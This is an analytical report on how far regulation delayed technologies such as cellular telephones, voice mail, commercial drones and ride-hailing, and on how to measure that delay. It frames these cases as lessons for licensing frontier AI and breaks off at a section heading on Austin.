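# How much regulation has slowed commercially valuable technologies, and what that implies for licensing frontier AI

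## How can one tell whether regulation slowed a technology?

Governments forbid many products, such as drugs, aircraft and radio transmitters, until an authority has approved them. Since about 2010, several well-funded technology companies have run into similar rules, with very different results. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told 23andMe, which sells genetic tests to consumers, to stop marketing its health reports, and new American customers went without them for about two years. In the same period Uber, whose phone app matches passengers with drivers, spread through cities whose taxi laws seemed to forbid it, including some that had banned it outright. The two cases suggest opposite lessons about what a licensing rule can do, so people arguing over licences for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) can cite whichever one supports their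 view. To choose on better grounds, they need a way to measure how far a rule delayed a technology, which is harder than counting the years between an application and an approval.

### Permits, liability and the ways around them

A permitting regime, also called prior approval or licensing, forbids an activity until an authority approves it. Under US drug law, for example, a manufacturer may not sell a new medicine until it has shown the FDA that the medicine is safe and effective. The main alternative is liability, under which a firm needs no permission but pays for the harm it does if its victims sue and win.

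Regulators can also act between those two points, by letting products onto the market and then looking for the dangerous ones. Peter Huber, in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983), called regulators who do this "exorcists" and those who control entry to the market "gatekeepers". The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin* (2017), an essay hostile to prior approval, argues that exorcists have to fight established companies, while gatekeepers face only newcomers and often have the established companies on their side. The losses from gatekeeping are also harder to see, because they are mostly things that never happened.

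Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four considerations for choosing between permits and lawsuits: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do, whether anyone would actually sue it, and what each system costs to run. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), concludes that neither approach is always better and that using both is generally best. So even a long delay does not by itself show that a permit rule was a mistake. Where a firm could do more damage than it could ever pay for, the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to take care, and some delay may be justified.

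Instead of waiting, firms can avoid a rule or try to change it. Regulatory arbitrage means avoiding a rule by moving, relabelling or splitting an activity so that the rule no longer covers it, as when a lender shifts loans into an affiliate outside the banking rules. The legal scholar Victor Fleischer, in an abstract posted on TaxProf Blog (2010), uses the term more narrowly, for deals that exploit the gap between their economics and their regulatory treatment. Regulatory entrepreneurship means building a business plan on getting the law changed, often while already operating. Barry and Pollman (2016), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, give the example of Tesla, which decided from the start to sell cars directly to buyers although many US states required manufacturers to go through independent dealers. Such companies often try to grow "too big to ban" before regulators act, as Pollman put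 it in The Regulatory Review's *On Startups and Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2023). They do not always need a new statute, because a regulator can choose not to enforce the existing law, which lawyers call enforcement discretion. Barry and Pollman point out that a credible promise of this is worth as much to the company as repeal.

Pre-emption occurs when a higher level of government overrides a lower one, as when a state legislature legalises a service that one of its cities has banned. A binding constraint is the obstacle whose removal would speed things up. If a company waits two years for a permit while its engineers need three years to make the product work, the engineering is the binding constraint and the permit has not delayed the company.

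### Four outcomes that look alike

"Regulation slowed it down" can describe at least four different events, and American telephone history has an example or a near-example of each.

The plainest form of slowing is delay everywhere, in which the same product reaches every market later than it would have. In 1981 AT&T, then the dominant US telephone company, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones and radio, for permission to offer voice mail through its network. The FCC refused to let AT&T combine the service with ordinary telephone service, and soon afterwards the court judgment that broke up AT&T barred its former local companies from offering voice mail at all. *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman 1997) reports that the competitors the FCC expected to serve homes and small businesses never did, and those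 customers waited until 1990. Worldwide delay is rarer than this kind of delay within one country, because it requires either many regulators who agree or one market so large that nobody builds the product without it.

Displacement is different because people in other countries still get the product. The first automatic cellular telephone systems opened in Tokyo in 1979 and in the Nordic countries in 1981, according to the IEEE Communications Society, and the American system began commercial service only on 13 October 1983. Hausman notes that the foreign networks used equipment invented at AT&T's Bell Labs. Displacement can be the worst outcome for a regulator worried about a danger that crosses borders, because the country goes without the service while the danger remains.

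Regulation may also change a product's form, which a count of years lost would miss. The FCC first proposed in 1970 to set aside 64 megahertz of radio spectrum for cellular service, but in 1982 it settled on two competing systems per city with 20 megahertz each. John Davis reports in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services* that AT&T estimated the smaller allotment raised the system's cost per user from about $650 to about $1,600.

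Finally, when regulation leads a company to abandon a technology, there is nothing to count. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Indiana, where the state replaced a strict regime, which capped the telephone company's rate of return, with a lighter one. *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services*, a statistical study of that change, found that the company began creating services at three times its old rate. The study's model implies that consumers would have received twelve times as many new services had the lighter rules applied throughout. That estimate is inferred from the company's later behaviour, because nobody can list the missing services.

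### Three ways to estimate a delay

Measuring delay requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. Researchers have three main ways to build one, and the cellular telephone is a case where their results can be compared.

The most natural method is to compare jurisdictions. Chicago got commercial cellular service about four years after Tokyo, but that gap measures the American delay only relative to another controlled market, because Japan's telephone system was a state monopoly with its own reasons to be slow. Jurisdictions also influence one another. Hausman thinks the FCC would have taken even longer without pressure from foreign launches. And the comparison misses any product that every country blocked or that no firm thought worth starting.

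A before-and-after comparison, like the Indiana study, follows one place as its rules change. In Indiana, expected approval delays nearly disappeared after the state loosened its rules. But a firm that expects looser rules next year has a strong incentive to postpone launches until then, which makes the old rules look worse and the new ones better than they were. Technology also improves over the same period, and regulators may loosen a rule because a product has become ready.

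One can also compare a firm's plans with what followed, though this makes it easy to mistake immature technology for regulatory delay. AT&T sent the FCC a technical description of a cellular system in December 1971, nearly twelve years before commercial service. *A Brief History of Mobile Communications*, an engineer's account, shows that microprocessors emerged during the dispute and influenced the design, but it also calls it remarkable how close the final system stayed to the first proposal. A trial is the strongest evidence of whether the technology was ready. Davis records that AT&T applied in July 1975 to run a trial system in Chicago, that Motorola and smaller radio companies opposed it, and that the FCC approved it in March 1977. The system opened in January 1979 and served 2,000 real customers, who were very satisfied. It is hard to attribute the delay after that to engineering.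 The cause of the delay before 1979 is less clear, though the regulator was responsible for the twenty months the trial spent awaiting approval. The trial and the Tokyo launch therefore both indicate that engineering cannot explain four to five years of the delay, and perhaps two more years are arguable.

The estimated delay depends on the start date. Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier* measures the cellphone delay from 1945, when the FCC's chairman promised the public "handie-talkies", to 1982. In a single paper, Hausman estimates the voice-mail delay at about ten years counting from the first proposal, and at five to seven years counting from when the service would probably have begun.

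Firms also have an incentive to exaggerate the effects of regulation. A company that misses a deadline would rather blame a regulator than its engineers, and a company waiting for a licence wants the wait to look expensive. In 2023 T-Mobile was waiting for radio licences it had won at an FCC auction. The Brattle Group's *Economic Impact of Delaying the Deployment of Auction 108 2.5 GHz Licenses* (2023), written for T-Mobile, estimated that the spectrum the company could use immediately was worth about $28 billion to consumers; with the rest of its new spectrum, the total was $42 billion, as Urgent Communications reported. The estimate may be sound, but no one commissioned an equally detailed study of the other side.

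Company forecasts can also be too low. In 1983 the consultants McKinsey told AT&T to expect 900,000 American cellular subscribers by 2000. Sheldon Hochheiser, an archivist at the IEEE History Center, notes that the industry passed that number in 1987 and had 109 million subscribers in 2000. If a regulator had asked AT&T in the 1970s what delay would cost, the company might well have given a trivial figure.

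### Putting a price on the cellular delay

Hausman's paper remains a clear attempt to turn such a delay into money. His starting point is an idea from the economist John Hicks. Before a product exists, consumers cannot buy it at any price, so its price is in effect so high that nobody buys. Hicks's "virtual price" is the lowest price at which demand would be zero. When the product arrives at an ordinary price, consumers gain the area under the demand curve between the virtual price and the actual one. This is consumer surplus, the difference between what people would have paid and what they did pay. If the demand curve is a straight line, the area is a triangle:

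gain = ½ × (virtual price − actual price) × quantity sold

Nobody observes the virtual price, the price at which demand would fall to zero, so Hausman inferred it from how demand responded to actual prices. Using prices and subscriber numbers from the thirty largest US metropolitan areas for 1989 to 1993, he estimated that a 1 per cent rise in price cut subscriptions by about 0.5 per cent. With a straight-line demand curve, that elasticity makes the gap between the virtual and actual price twice the actual price, so the triangle that measures consumers' gain equals total spending. Americans were spending about $24 billion a year on cellular service, so Hausman's lower-bound estimate of their annual gain is $24.2 billion.

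Hausman also tried a curved demand function with a constant elasticity. The area under such a curve is infinite when the elasticity is below one, so he counted only the part between the current price and the 1985 price, which gave $49.8 billion a year. The standard error is $22.6 billion, so the 95 per cent range is roughly $5 billion to $94 billion.

Hausman then raised the lower bound to $31 billion because the straight line implied a virtual price of only $97 a month, when some customers were already paying $125. This looks like a mistake. The average bill was $49, and his calculation gives $24.2 billion only if $97 is the difference between the virtual and actual prices. The virtual price was therefore about $146, which is above $125, so the lower bound should stay at $24 billion.

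Hausman estimated what Americans would have gained from cellular service in 1983 if it had started ten years earlier. He put the gain at $33.5 billion a year in 1994 dollars if the price had been 50 per cent above its 1994 level, and at $16.7 billion if demand had also been half as large. Both figures assume a curved demand function, and a straight-line one would cut them by more than half. He estimates that the whole delay lasted seven to ten years and cost nearly $100 billion in total, but he doesn't give a year-by-year sum. An earlier study by Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelley, which Kwerel and Williams cite in *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum*, put the cost at more than $86 billion.

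Gregory Rosston, one of two economists who published comments alongside the paper, disputed its account of what would have happened without the delay. He was then deputy chief economist of the FCC, and so not a neutral critic. He argued that handsets would have been much more expensive in an earlier launch than a 50 per cent increase allows for, since they cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. He also argued that the delay may have spared consumers a monopoly, because the FCC's decisions of 1974 and 1975 would have licensed a single operator in each city. The monopoly argument is weaker than it looks, because a single operator with all the spectrum would have had much lower costs per user. The price argument is serious, because it suggests that few people would have bought a cellular telephone in the mid-1970s and that most of the loss fell in the last years before 1983.

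Ariel Pakes distrusted much of the statistical work but found the lower bound of around $20 billion a year believable, because the keenest business user must have valued a mobile telephone at more than $100 a month. Pakes also listed omissions that make the estimate too low, such as producers' lost profits and the inventions nobody attempted because delay had made them look unprofitable, and others that make it too high, since Hausman did not ask whether the delay had any benefits. Hausman also had a stake in the subject, having testified for the local telephone companies in an FCC proceeding over the pricing rules that he attacks in the second half of his paper.

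Leaving out the benefits of regulation matters more for some technologies than for others. In the voice-mail case, Hausman did estimate the harm the FCC feared, which was that AT&T would add the costs of the new service to ordinary telephone bills. He put it below $100,000, against a gain of more than $1 billion. He made no such estimate for cellular service, but that dispute was about spectrum and market power, and few people thought the telephones dangerous. Permits for medical tests and driverless cars, however, exist to prevent harm. Hausman's method would count what customers lost by waiting but not the accidents avoided. Counting safety effects could also increase the estimated loss, since, as Huber warned, a gatekeeper can keep out a product safer than the one people already use.

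## How long did aviation rules hold back commercial drones?

Drones make it unusually easy to see what a rule held back, because for years the United States regulated the same machine differently for hobby and commercial use. Before 2014, an American could fly a small camera drone over a neighbour's field for fun without permission. If the neighbour paid for the pictures, the flight needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls the country's airspace, and almost no private business could get it.

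The FAA set out this position in a 2007 notice. *Grounding Innovation* (Ravich, 2018) explains that there were few legal ways around it. Police forces, state universities and other public bodies could apply for a certificate, and the FAA issued 423 of those in 2013. A company could fly under one only with a public partner. It could also seek an experimental certificate, but could not carry goods for hire under it. Ravich, a law professor and former general counsel to a drone company, opposed the FAA's approach.

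The FAA rarely punished people who ignored the ban. In October 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a powered glider around the University of Virginia to shoot paid video. He flew it through a tunnel with vehicles in it and, by the FAA's account, straight at a person on the pavement. The FAA fined him $10,000 for reckless flying. An administrative judge threw out the fine in March 2014 because the agency had never made a binding rule for model aircraft, and the ban's legality was uncertain until the National Transportation Safety Board reversed him that November. As of June 2016, according to Ravich, the FAA seemed to have fined nobody just for flying commercially. Cautious companies therefore waited while others filmed weddings and houses for sale.

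In 2012, Congress passed a law that called for a final rule on small drones by August 2014 and the safe integration of civil drones into the national airspace by 30 September 2015. The FAA published its draft rule in February 2015 and the final rule in June 2016. A 2014 audit by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, quoted by Ravich, found some causes of delay that no official could have fixed quickly. The FAA and the industry had not agreed on standards for equipment that would let a drone detect other aircraft or keep a reliable radio link to its pilot. But the audit also found that the FAA was failing to collect safety data properly and had no adequate training for air traffic controllers.

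The same law let the FAA exempt individual operators in the meantime. The first six, exempted on 25 September 2014, were film-makers working on closed sets, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, and only 33 more exemptions followed by March 2015, although hundreds of firms had applied. The FAA then began giving exempted operators a standard airspace permission for daytime flights at up to 200 feet, and approvals multiplied. The Center for the Study of the Drone (2016), at Bard College, analysed 2,732 exemptions issued by the end of 2015. The Inspector General counted more than 5,500 by December 2016 in *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016).

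The general rule, Part 107, took effect in August 2016. It let anyone aged 16 or over with a remote pilot certificate fly a drone of less than 55 pounds for money, in daylight, below 400 feet, within sight and away from people. Cheap, capable camera drones went on sale around 2013 and hobbyists were flying them, so engineering limits did not hold businesses back. For flights of this kind, a firm that got an exemption in 2015 lost about two years, and one that waited for Part 107 lost about three.

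### Flying out of sight

Part 107 left out the permission that matters most commercially, which is to fly beyond the pilot's visual line of sight. Suppose a pilot could follow a small drone by eye for a full mile, which is generous. The area within reach would be about 3 square miles, whereas each of Amazon's delivery sites serves about 175. A company could post observers along the route, but then it would be paying several people to deliver one parcel. Inspection has the same problem. The utility Southern Company has 29,000 miles of transmission lines, according to the National Business Aviation Association in NBAA's *Long-Awaited Proposed BVLOS Drone Rule Published*. ("BVLOS" stands for beyond visual line of sight.)

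Under Part 107, operators need a waiver to fly a drone out of sight. They must send the FAA a full description of the flight and evidence that it would be safe, and the FAA can refuse, or approve with conditions. It expects much more evidence for a crowded city than for empty countryside. By late November 2017 the FAA had issued 1,208 waivers, of which 70 per cent covered night flying and only 17 per cent, about 200, covered flight out of sight. The head of AT&T's drone programme preferred to stay within the ordinary rules rather than haggle over waivers.

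Delivery companies need more than a waiver; they must obtain FAA certification as air carriers, known as Part 135, and exemptions from rules that assume a pilot on board. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) dates the first exemptions for flights beyond the operator's sight to 2023 and lists seven certificated drone carriers in total. It also records that in 2021 the FAA made general rules for flying at night and over people, the two most common subjects of the early waivers. Under those rules, operators could make such flights without requesting a waiver.

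The same change for flights beyond the operator's sight has taken far longer. In June 2021 the FAA convened a committee that included members from Amazon and Wing, Alphabet's drone company. The committee delivered some 70 recommendations in March 2022. In 2024 Congress gave the FAA four months to propose a rule. The FAA published its proposal, Part 108, on 7 August 2025, nearly eleven months late.

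Under Part 108, regulators would approve operators instead of each operation. Small, low-risk operations would need a permit, and larger or riskier ones a certificate. The rule would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds and make the company, instead of an individual pilot, responsible for safety. The proposal would also end the existing waivers for flying drones out of the pilot's sight. Pilot Institute, a training company, warns that this could ground operators who have flown safely for years but cannot afford the automation that Part 108 assumes, according to the trade site DroneXL.

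Most of the controversy concerns which aircraft must give way. Crewed aircraft have always had priority over drones in American airspace. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would have to yield to a drone, except near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. More than half of the roughly 3,100 substantive comments the FAA received addressed this question. The agency reopened the comment period in January 2026, and a 1 February deadline set by President Trump passed without a rule. The rule reached the White House office that reviews federal regulations on 10 July (Harrison 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still there on 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress (Ryan 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

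### What grew in the meantime

The industry grew despite the rules. The number of certified remote pilots rose about 17 per cent a year, from 269,030 in March 2022 (FAA figures published by DroneXL, 2022) to 481,760 in November 2025 (FAA, *Drones by the Numbers*, 2025). Commercial drone registrations rose more slowly, from 321,370 to 453,635. Most of this growth needed no waiver, since Part 107 already allowed short flights for photography, surveying and similar work.

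Deliveries were slower to start but are now growing fast. *Amazon, Uber, DoorDash, and Walmart are taking the delivery wars* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Walmart, which uses Wing and the Californian company Zipline, announced its millionth drone delivery in May 2026 and was approaching two million by August. In August Amazon, with 11 American sites, said it would serve nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year, six times its existing coverage. It announced this expansion while Part 108 was still under review, so for a company of Amazon's size, certificates and exemptions are a large fixed cost rather than a barrier.

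Drone delivery totals remain small. Amazon had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages by drone in 2026, roughly what its American network handles in an hour. DoorDash counted tens of thousands of drone deliveries, compared with more than 10 billion orders.

Case-by-case permission relieved some of the pressure because the firms with the most money and the best lawyers could get some operations approved, which gave them less reason to defy the FAA or leave. The FAA also gained experience with operations it had not yet written rules for. Smaller companies were at a disadvantage because they could not spread the cost of an application over thousands of flights.

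### Abroad and back

Some companies went abroad for a time. In December 2014 Amazon wrote to the FAA to complain about its limits on testing. It tested drones in British Columbia in 2015 and made its first delivery to a customer in December 2016, near Cambridge in England. Zipline chose Rwanda, where it began flying blood to hospitals in October 2016. American rules did permit occasional demonstrations, and 7-Eleven and the drone maker Flirtey had already delivered food and drinks to a house in Nevada. But companies could not get permission to run a regular service in the United States.

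Going abroad made sense partly because no American city could offer looser flight rules. The FAA has authority over the whole national airspace, and local governments can do little to loosen or tighten its rules. In 2017, a federal judge struck down restrictions in Newton, Massachusetts, that banned flying drones out of the operator's sight and required permission for low flights over private land.

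Zipline and Amazon both came back to the United States. Zipline now flies in Dallas, Houston, Cleveland and north-west Arkansas, and told Fortune that it makes about 4,300 deliveries a day worldwide. Amazon reports thousands a day from its American sites. It has not given up on Britain, where one of its drones crashed into a garden in Darlington in July 2026. The rules pushed early trials overseas and delayed a small service for American customers by several years, but they did not drive the industry away permanently.

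The drone industry's trade association analysed early exemptions and found that about 65 per cent of the aircraft named in them came from the Chinese firm DJI, according to Precision Farming Dealer. American rules on flying for pay explain little of DJI's lead in manufacturing, because American companies were free to sell drones to hobbyists throughout.

### What the industry said delay would cost

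That trade association, the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), had published an estimate of the cost of delay in 2013. Its report, *The Economic Impact of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Integration in the United States*, written by an airline analyst and an economist, forecast $82.1 billion of economic impact between 2015 and 2025, and more than 70,000 new jobs in the first three years. It estimated that each year of delay would cost the country more than $10 billion, or $27.6 million a day. A lobbyist for the association was still using the daily figure in 2014.

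The $10 billion is not what it appears to be. The forecast gives $13.7 billion for the first three years, with sales doubling in the second year, growing by half in the third and rising 5 per cent a year after that. On those assumptions the impact is:

- $2.3 billion in 2015
- $6.8 billion in 2017
- $10.1 billion in 2025

The daily loss of $27.6 million is $10.1 billion divided by 365, so the headline figure is the forecast for 2025, the last and largest year. Starting everything a year late would reduce the total through 2025 by that amount, but most of it would arrive in 2026. The loss during the first year of waiting would have been less than a quarter as large.

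The forecast's "economic impact" is also the wrong measure, because it counts spending on drones plus the further spending it generates, whereas Hausman's cellular estimate counted what customers gained beyond what they paid. The forecast assumes that drones would cause no net job losses.

The forecast was based on telephone interviews with 30 industry experts and a comparison of the number of drones on Japanese farms with the area of farmland. It predicted sales of roughly 120,000 drones a year, with about 100,000 going to American farmers, about 10,000 to police and fire services, and about 10,000 to all other customers combined. Freight came last in its list of uses.

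After 2016, the number of drones roughly matched the forecast, though later than predicted. The Flight Safety Foundation reported 122,000 drones registered for non-hobby purposes in early 2018, about 18 months after Part 107 took effect. New commercial registrations reached more than 135,000 in 2024 and fell to about 126,000 in 2025, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA reports lower drone commercial registrations but stronger forecast growth*. The forecast value per drone was probably much too high. The forecast compared the price of a public-safety drone to that of a police car and predicted 34,000 American manufacturing jobs, but businesses mostly bought Chinese camera drones. One of its authors told Fortune in 2013 that beyond the first few years "a lot of uncertainty comes into the picture", but the $10 billion figure was repeated without that caution.

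### Was the caution justified?

Ravich argues that commercial drones should have been a "permissionless innovation", meaning that anyone may fly and the authorities deal with careless operators afterwards. His best point is that permits mostly burden people who are already careful. The Inspector General's 2016 audit supports this. It found that the FAA did not check whether exempted operators understood the conditions of their exemptions, and that some were flying without the required pilot's licence. Permits also don't stop people who never apply. The National Football League recorded more than 2,800 drones in restricted airspace near its stadiums in the 2023 season, compared with about a dozen in 2017.

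For short flights within sight, Ravich is largely right. The ban on paid flights probably prevented few accidents, since hobbyists were making the same flights with the same drones. But some in the industry still wanted new rules, because without them the old prohibitions stayed in force. In 2017 the head of PrecisionHawk, Ravich's former company, told President Trump that "we actually need a little bit more regulation".

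It is much harder to rely on lawsuits when drones fly beyond their operators' sight. Pilots of light aircraft avoid collisions mainly by looking, which a distant drone operator cannot do. If the two collide, the operator may be unable to pay for the damage, and Shavell gave this problem as one reason to prefer permits to liability. About 90 per cent of the nearly 3,000 companies in AUVSI's analysis of exemptions had fewer than ten employees and less than $1 million in annual revenue. Insurance might cover the damages, but AUVSI described liability in its own forecast as "one of the many great unknowns" of the industry.

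*Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, sets out specific safety objections to Part 108. The FAA would require drones to detect aircraft that are not broadcasting their position, but only in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most crowded areas. Population density helps predict whether a falling drone would hit someone, but it is a poor guide to whether a drone will meet an aeroplane. Crop-spraying aircraft fly low over farmland, where a drone could lack the equipment to detect an old aeroplane that does not broadcast its position, yet the aeroplane's pilot would have to give way to a drone that is very hard to see. CSIS still supports a rule, but wants it to require detection equipment wherever such encounters are a real risk.

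So there was a good reason to require approval for these flights and some reason to take time over it, but these do not excuse the whole delay. Much of the argument is about whether drone companies should pay for better sensors or owners of old aircraft should pay for transmitters, and another year of review will not make either side want to pay.

### Batteries, noise and warehouses

Drone delivery would have been slow even without these rules. In 2013 Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, predicted drone deliveries within four or five years. *Amazon isn’t giving up on Jeff Bezos’ drone deliveries dream* (Herrera, 2026) describes what went wrong. Former employees told Herrera that Amazon hired too few people who understood the regulatory system, then brought in a Boeing executive in 2020 and lost many of the original engineers, which stalled the project again. Certification was a key obstacle, because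 the FAA's standards assumed human pilots. But Amazon's drones still reach only about seven miles and carry five pounds, and they need a clear space to drop a parcel, so they work mainly in suburbs. Amazon left two early sites, in California and Texas, where some residents had complained about the noise. In 2025 two of its drones hit a crane in Arizona.

Postal Times' *Amazon to scale up drone delivery in 2026, CEO says* reports that Amazon can expand now because it has more than 85 same-day warehouses close to customers, stocked with its 90,000 most popular products, from which drones can take off. This reason, given by chief executive Andy Jassy, is unrelated to the FAA. A drone with a seven-mile range could not reach customers from a warehouse thirty miles away. Jassy expects 500 million drone deliveries a year by the end of the decade, which would be about 7 per cent of Amazon's present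 American volume. Some retailers doubt that customers will keep paying for fast delivery.

Regulation probably held back the first regular delivery services, but since the exemptions of 2023, range, noise, cost and warehouse locations have mattered at least as much. Flights to inspect power lines and pipelines don't depend on warehouses or customers' gardens, and most of their value comes from covering long distances, so the missing rule is more likely to be what limits them. If the FAA could have started drafting that rule when the committee reported in March 2022, four years and nine months had passed by December 2026. If any contested rule takes a year or two, about three years of that is avoidable delay.

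## Why did taxi licensing stop Uber in some places and not in others?

American taxi law came mostly from cities, whereas drone companies faced a single regulator with authority over all American airspace. A ride-hailing company that lost in one city could still operate in others or ask the state to overrule the city. Uber gave its first rides in San Francisco in 2010 and by 2018 operated in more than 250 American cities. In Germany, a court banned Uber's low-cost service nationwide within a year of the service's launch.

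### What a taxi licence controlled

Most big American cities required taxis to have medallions, permits that the city issued in fixed numbers and that owners could usually sell. Cities also set fares and decided where taxis could pick people up. Drivers typically needed a commercial licence, a fingerprint check, commercial insurance and regular vehicle inspections. Licensing therefore screened cars and drivers and also limited the number of taxis.

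The limit on taxi numbers made medallions valuable. *Regulating Uber* (Thelen 2018), which compares the United States, Germany and Sweden, puts the price of a New York medallion at about $1.3 million in 2014 and about $250,000 two years later. Medallion owners had a strong reason to fight Uber, but they made poor public champions of taxi regulation, because a company could campaign against the "taxi monopoly" and describe the safety checks as another way of protecting it.

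Uber began with professional chauffeurs in luxury cars. In 2012 Uber and its rival Lyft started letting ordinary people carry passengers in their own cars (Goodin and Moran 2017, *Transportation Network Companies*, testimony to a Texas Senate committee). Uber calls this service UberX in the United States and sold it in Europe as UberPop. Most of the conflict was about these drivers, who had no taxi licence.

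### Entering without a licence

The companies usually entered a city without asking permission. When officials objected, the companies replied that taxi rules did not apply to them because they were technology companies connecting drivers with passengers. *By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2024) describes this sequence and the heavy subsidies that accompanied it. Barry and Pollman report that Uber cut fares by a quarter in San Francisco and Los Angeles and paid its drivers the difference. The low fares also attracted riders who would complain if a regulator tried to take the service away.

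Uber could reach its riders through the app. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered it to stop operating, Uber sent its customers there the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds wrote to him within days. It also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the number of Uber cars. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for every ride and linked to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan.

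The companies then lobbied states for laws that overrode local rules. By 2016 Uber had 370 lobbyists working in 44 states. Rosebrook (2019), in *Who Governs What?*, assembled every American state and local ride-hailing rule through 2018 and found that states overrode cities when the companies lobbied them, particularly in the year after a city had imposed restrictions, and not in response to the service's arrival. Of the 35 state-level regimes that Goodin and Moran reviewed in 2016, 21 displaced local authority.

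Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, call this result "disruptive regulation". A newcomer successfully ignored the taxi rules, and legislators then wrote separate rules for it without repealing the old ones. Two regimes now govern very similar trips.

Wen and colleagues count 130 local bans on ride-hailing in 64 American cities between 2009 and 2019, including penalties on companies that ignored a ban and cases where a company left town after a city announced new rules. Few of the bans lasted. *Uber Über Regulation?*, a study of the 40 largest American cities, found that regulators approved ride-hailing in 31 of them and rarely enforced the law harshly even while the companies were operating illegally. By May 2016, 33 states had passed ride-hailing laws, some of them covering only insurance. By 2019 the service was legal in 49 states.

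Ride-hailing companies waited longer for legal status in some states than in others. California's utilities commission fined three companies $20,000 each in 2012 and legalised their business the next year. Ohio's governor signed a ridesharing law two years after Uber arrived, according to Uber's *Ohio Embraces Ridesharing* (2015). Deerfield and Elert (2023), in *Entrepreneurship and Regulatory Voids*, measured the time between local rollout, which was often illegal, and legalisation in each state. States with greater "regulatory freedom", meaning lighter regulation in general, legalised sooner. It is hard to tell whether the lighter rules made the difference or whether the legislators who kept rules light also liked Uber. The companies lacked legal security during this interval, but passengers were mostly getting rides.

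### When the strategy works

Barry and Pollman describe the conditions under which a company can grow first and change the law later. It must be able to add users quickly and cheaply, as a software company can but an advertising agency can't. It must also be in frequent contact with users and know where they live, so that it can direct their complaints to the right politician. Having some rich users helps, because American policy tends to follow the preferences of high earners. It also helps if other users have modest incomes and sympathetic stories. Uber had both kinds of user in New York, where its advertisements showed immigrant drivers explaining how the work supported their families.

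Whether a company can defy a law depends as much on the law as on the business. A company can treat a modest fine as a running cost, as Uber did when it paid its drivers' fines in Paris, but it can't treat prison that way. Some American states make unlicensed money transfer a felony, and Barry and Pollman think this has made mobile payment companies much more careful. State and local laws are easier targets than national ones because campaigns cost less, change comes faster and a company can choose where to fight. When Portland, Oregon, refused to admit Uber in 2014, the company opened across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and then in Portland's suburbs. The mayor said it had "surrounded us". A company also does better when politicians rather than courts decide the dispute, because thousands of angry emails don't sway judges with secure jobs.

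Barry and Pollman drew this list largely from companies that had succeeded in the United States, so it is likely to fit those cases, and Austin and Europe are better tests of it.

### Did calling on riders help?

Wen and colleagues tested one part of the strategy, the appeal to users, across the American states from 2012 to 2019. For each state and year they recorded whether the companies had asked riders to petition the state government, what share of the state's registered lobbyists worked for them, and whether the state had passed a law permitting ride-hailing. They then gave each state that had legalised a strictness score from zero to four, with one point for each of these rules, all of which the taxi industry wanted and the companies opposed:

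- insurance above the level that the companies had agreed with insurers in 2015
- fingerprint checks on drivers
- an extra commercial licence for drivers
- a yearly vehicle inspection by a third party

The companies did not choose at random where to run petitions, so comparing states with and without them would mix up the effect of a petition with the reasons for starting one. To separate the two, the researchers needed an instrument, something that predicts petitions but affects ride-hailing law only through them. They used protests by Airbnb hosts. Airbnb had grown in the same cities at the same time and met similar hostility, but its hosts were protesting about different bills before different committees. The researchers predicted petitions from these protests and added the part of petitioning that the protests did not explain to their main model, where it should absorb the hidden reasons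 for petitioning.

States where the companies had enlisted their riders in a petition were more than four times as likely to legalise ride-hailing, but their rules scored over 75 per cent higher for strictness than those of similar states without a petition. When the companies' share of lobbyists was one standard deviation higher, the chance of legalisation was almost 50 per cent higher and the strictness score was about 20 per cent lower.

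Riders' petitions helped legalise ride-hailing but also led to stricter rules, perhaps because riders wanted the service to be safe as well as legal. Wen and colleagues found that both effects were larger where elections were close, which suggests that legislators were paying attention to voters. Where the press had reported more on crimes and crashes involving ride-hailing, petitions helped legalisation less and raised strictness more. Petitions led to stricter rules only where riders could edit the message they sent to lawmakers, though those with fixed wording from the company still helped legalisation. The researchers could not read the messages, so the idea that riders were asking for more protection remains a guess.

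The link also held for rules that states passed after legalisation, so it seems not to be explained by companies accepting stricter rules in exchange for legal status.

Wen and colleagues make no causal claim, since Airbnb's fortunes in a legislature might be connected with Uber's. There is also more reason to trust the link between petitions and legalisation than the link between petitions and strict rules. Companies most needed petitions where legislators were unfriendly. That would make petitions look less useful for legalisation than they were, but it would also make them look responsible for strict rules that those legislators wanted anyway.

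The effect on strictness is also small in absolute terms. In 2019 ten states had the higher insurance standard, five required fingerprints, ten required the extra licence and fourteen required the inspection. That is 39 rules among 49 states, so an increase of 75 per cent is less than one additional rule in a typical state. Uber may still have noticed the drawback. Its petitions peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, while the number of its lobbyists kept growing.

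### Austin, 2015 to 2017

Austin is the best-known American city to have beaten the companies, and the victory lasted about a year.

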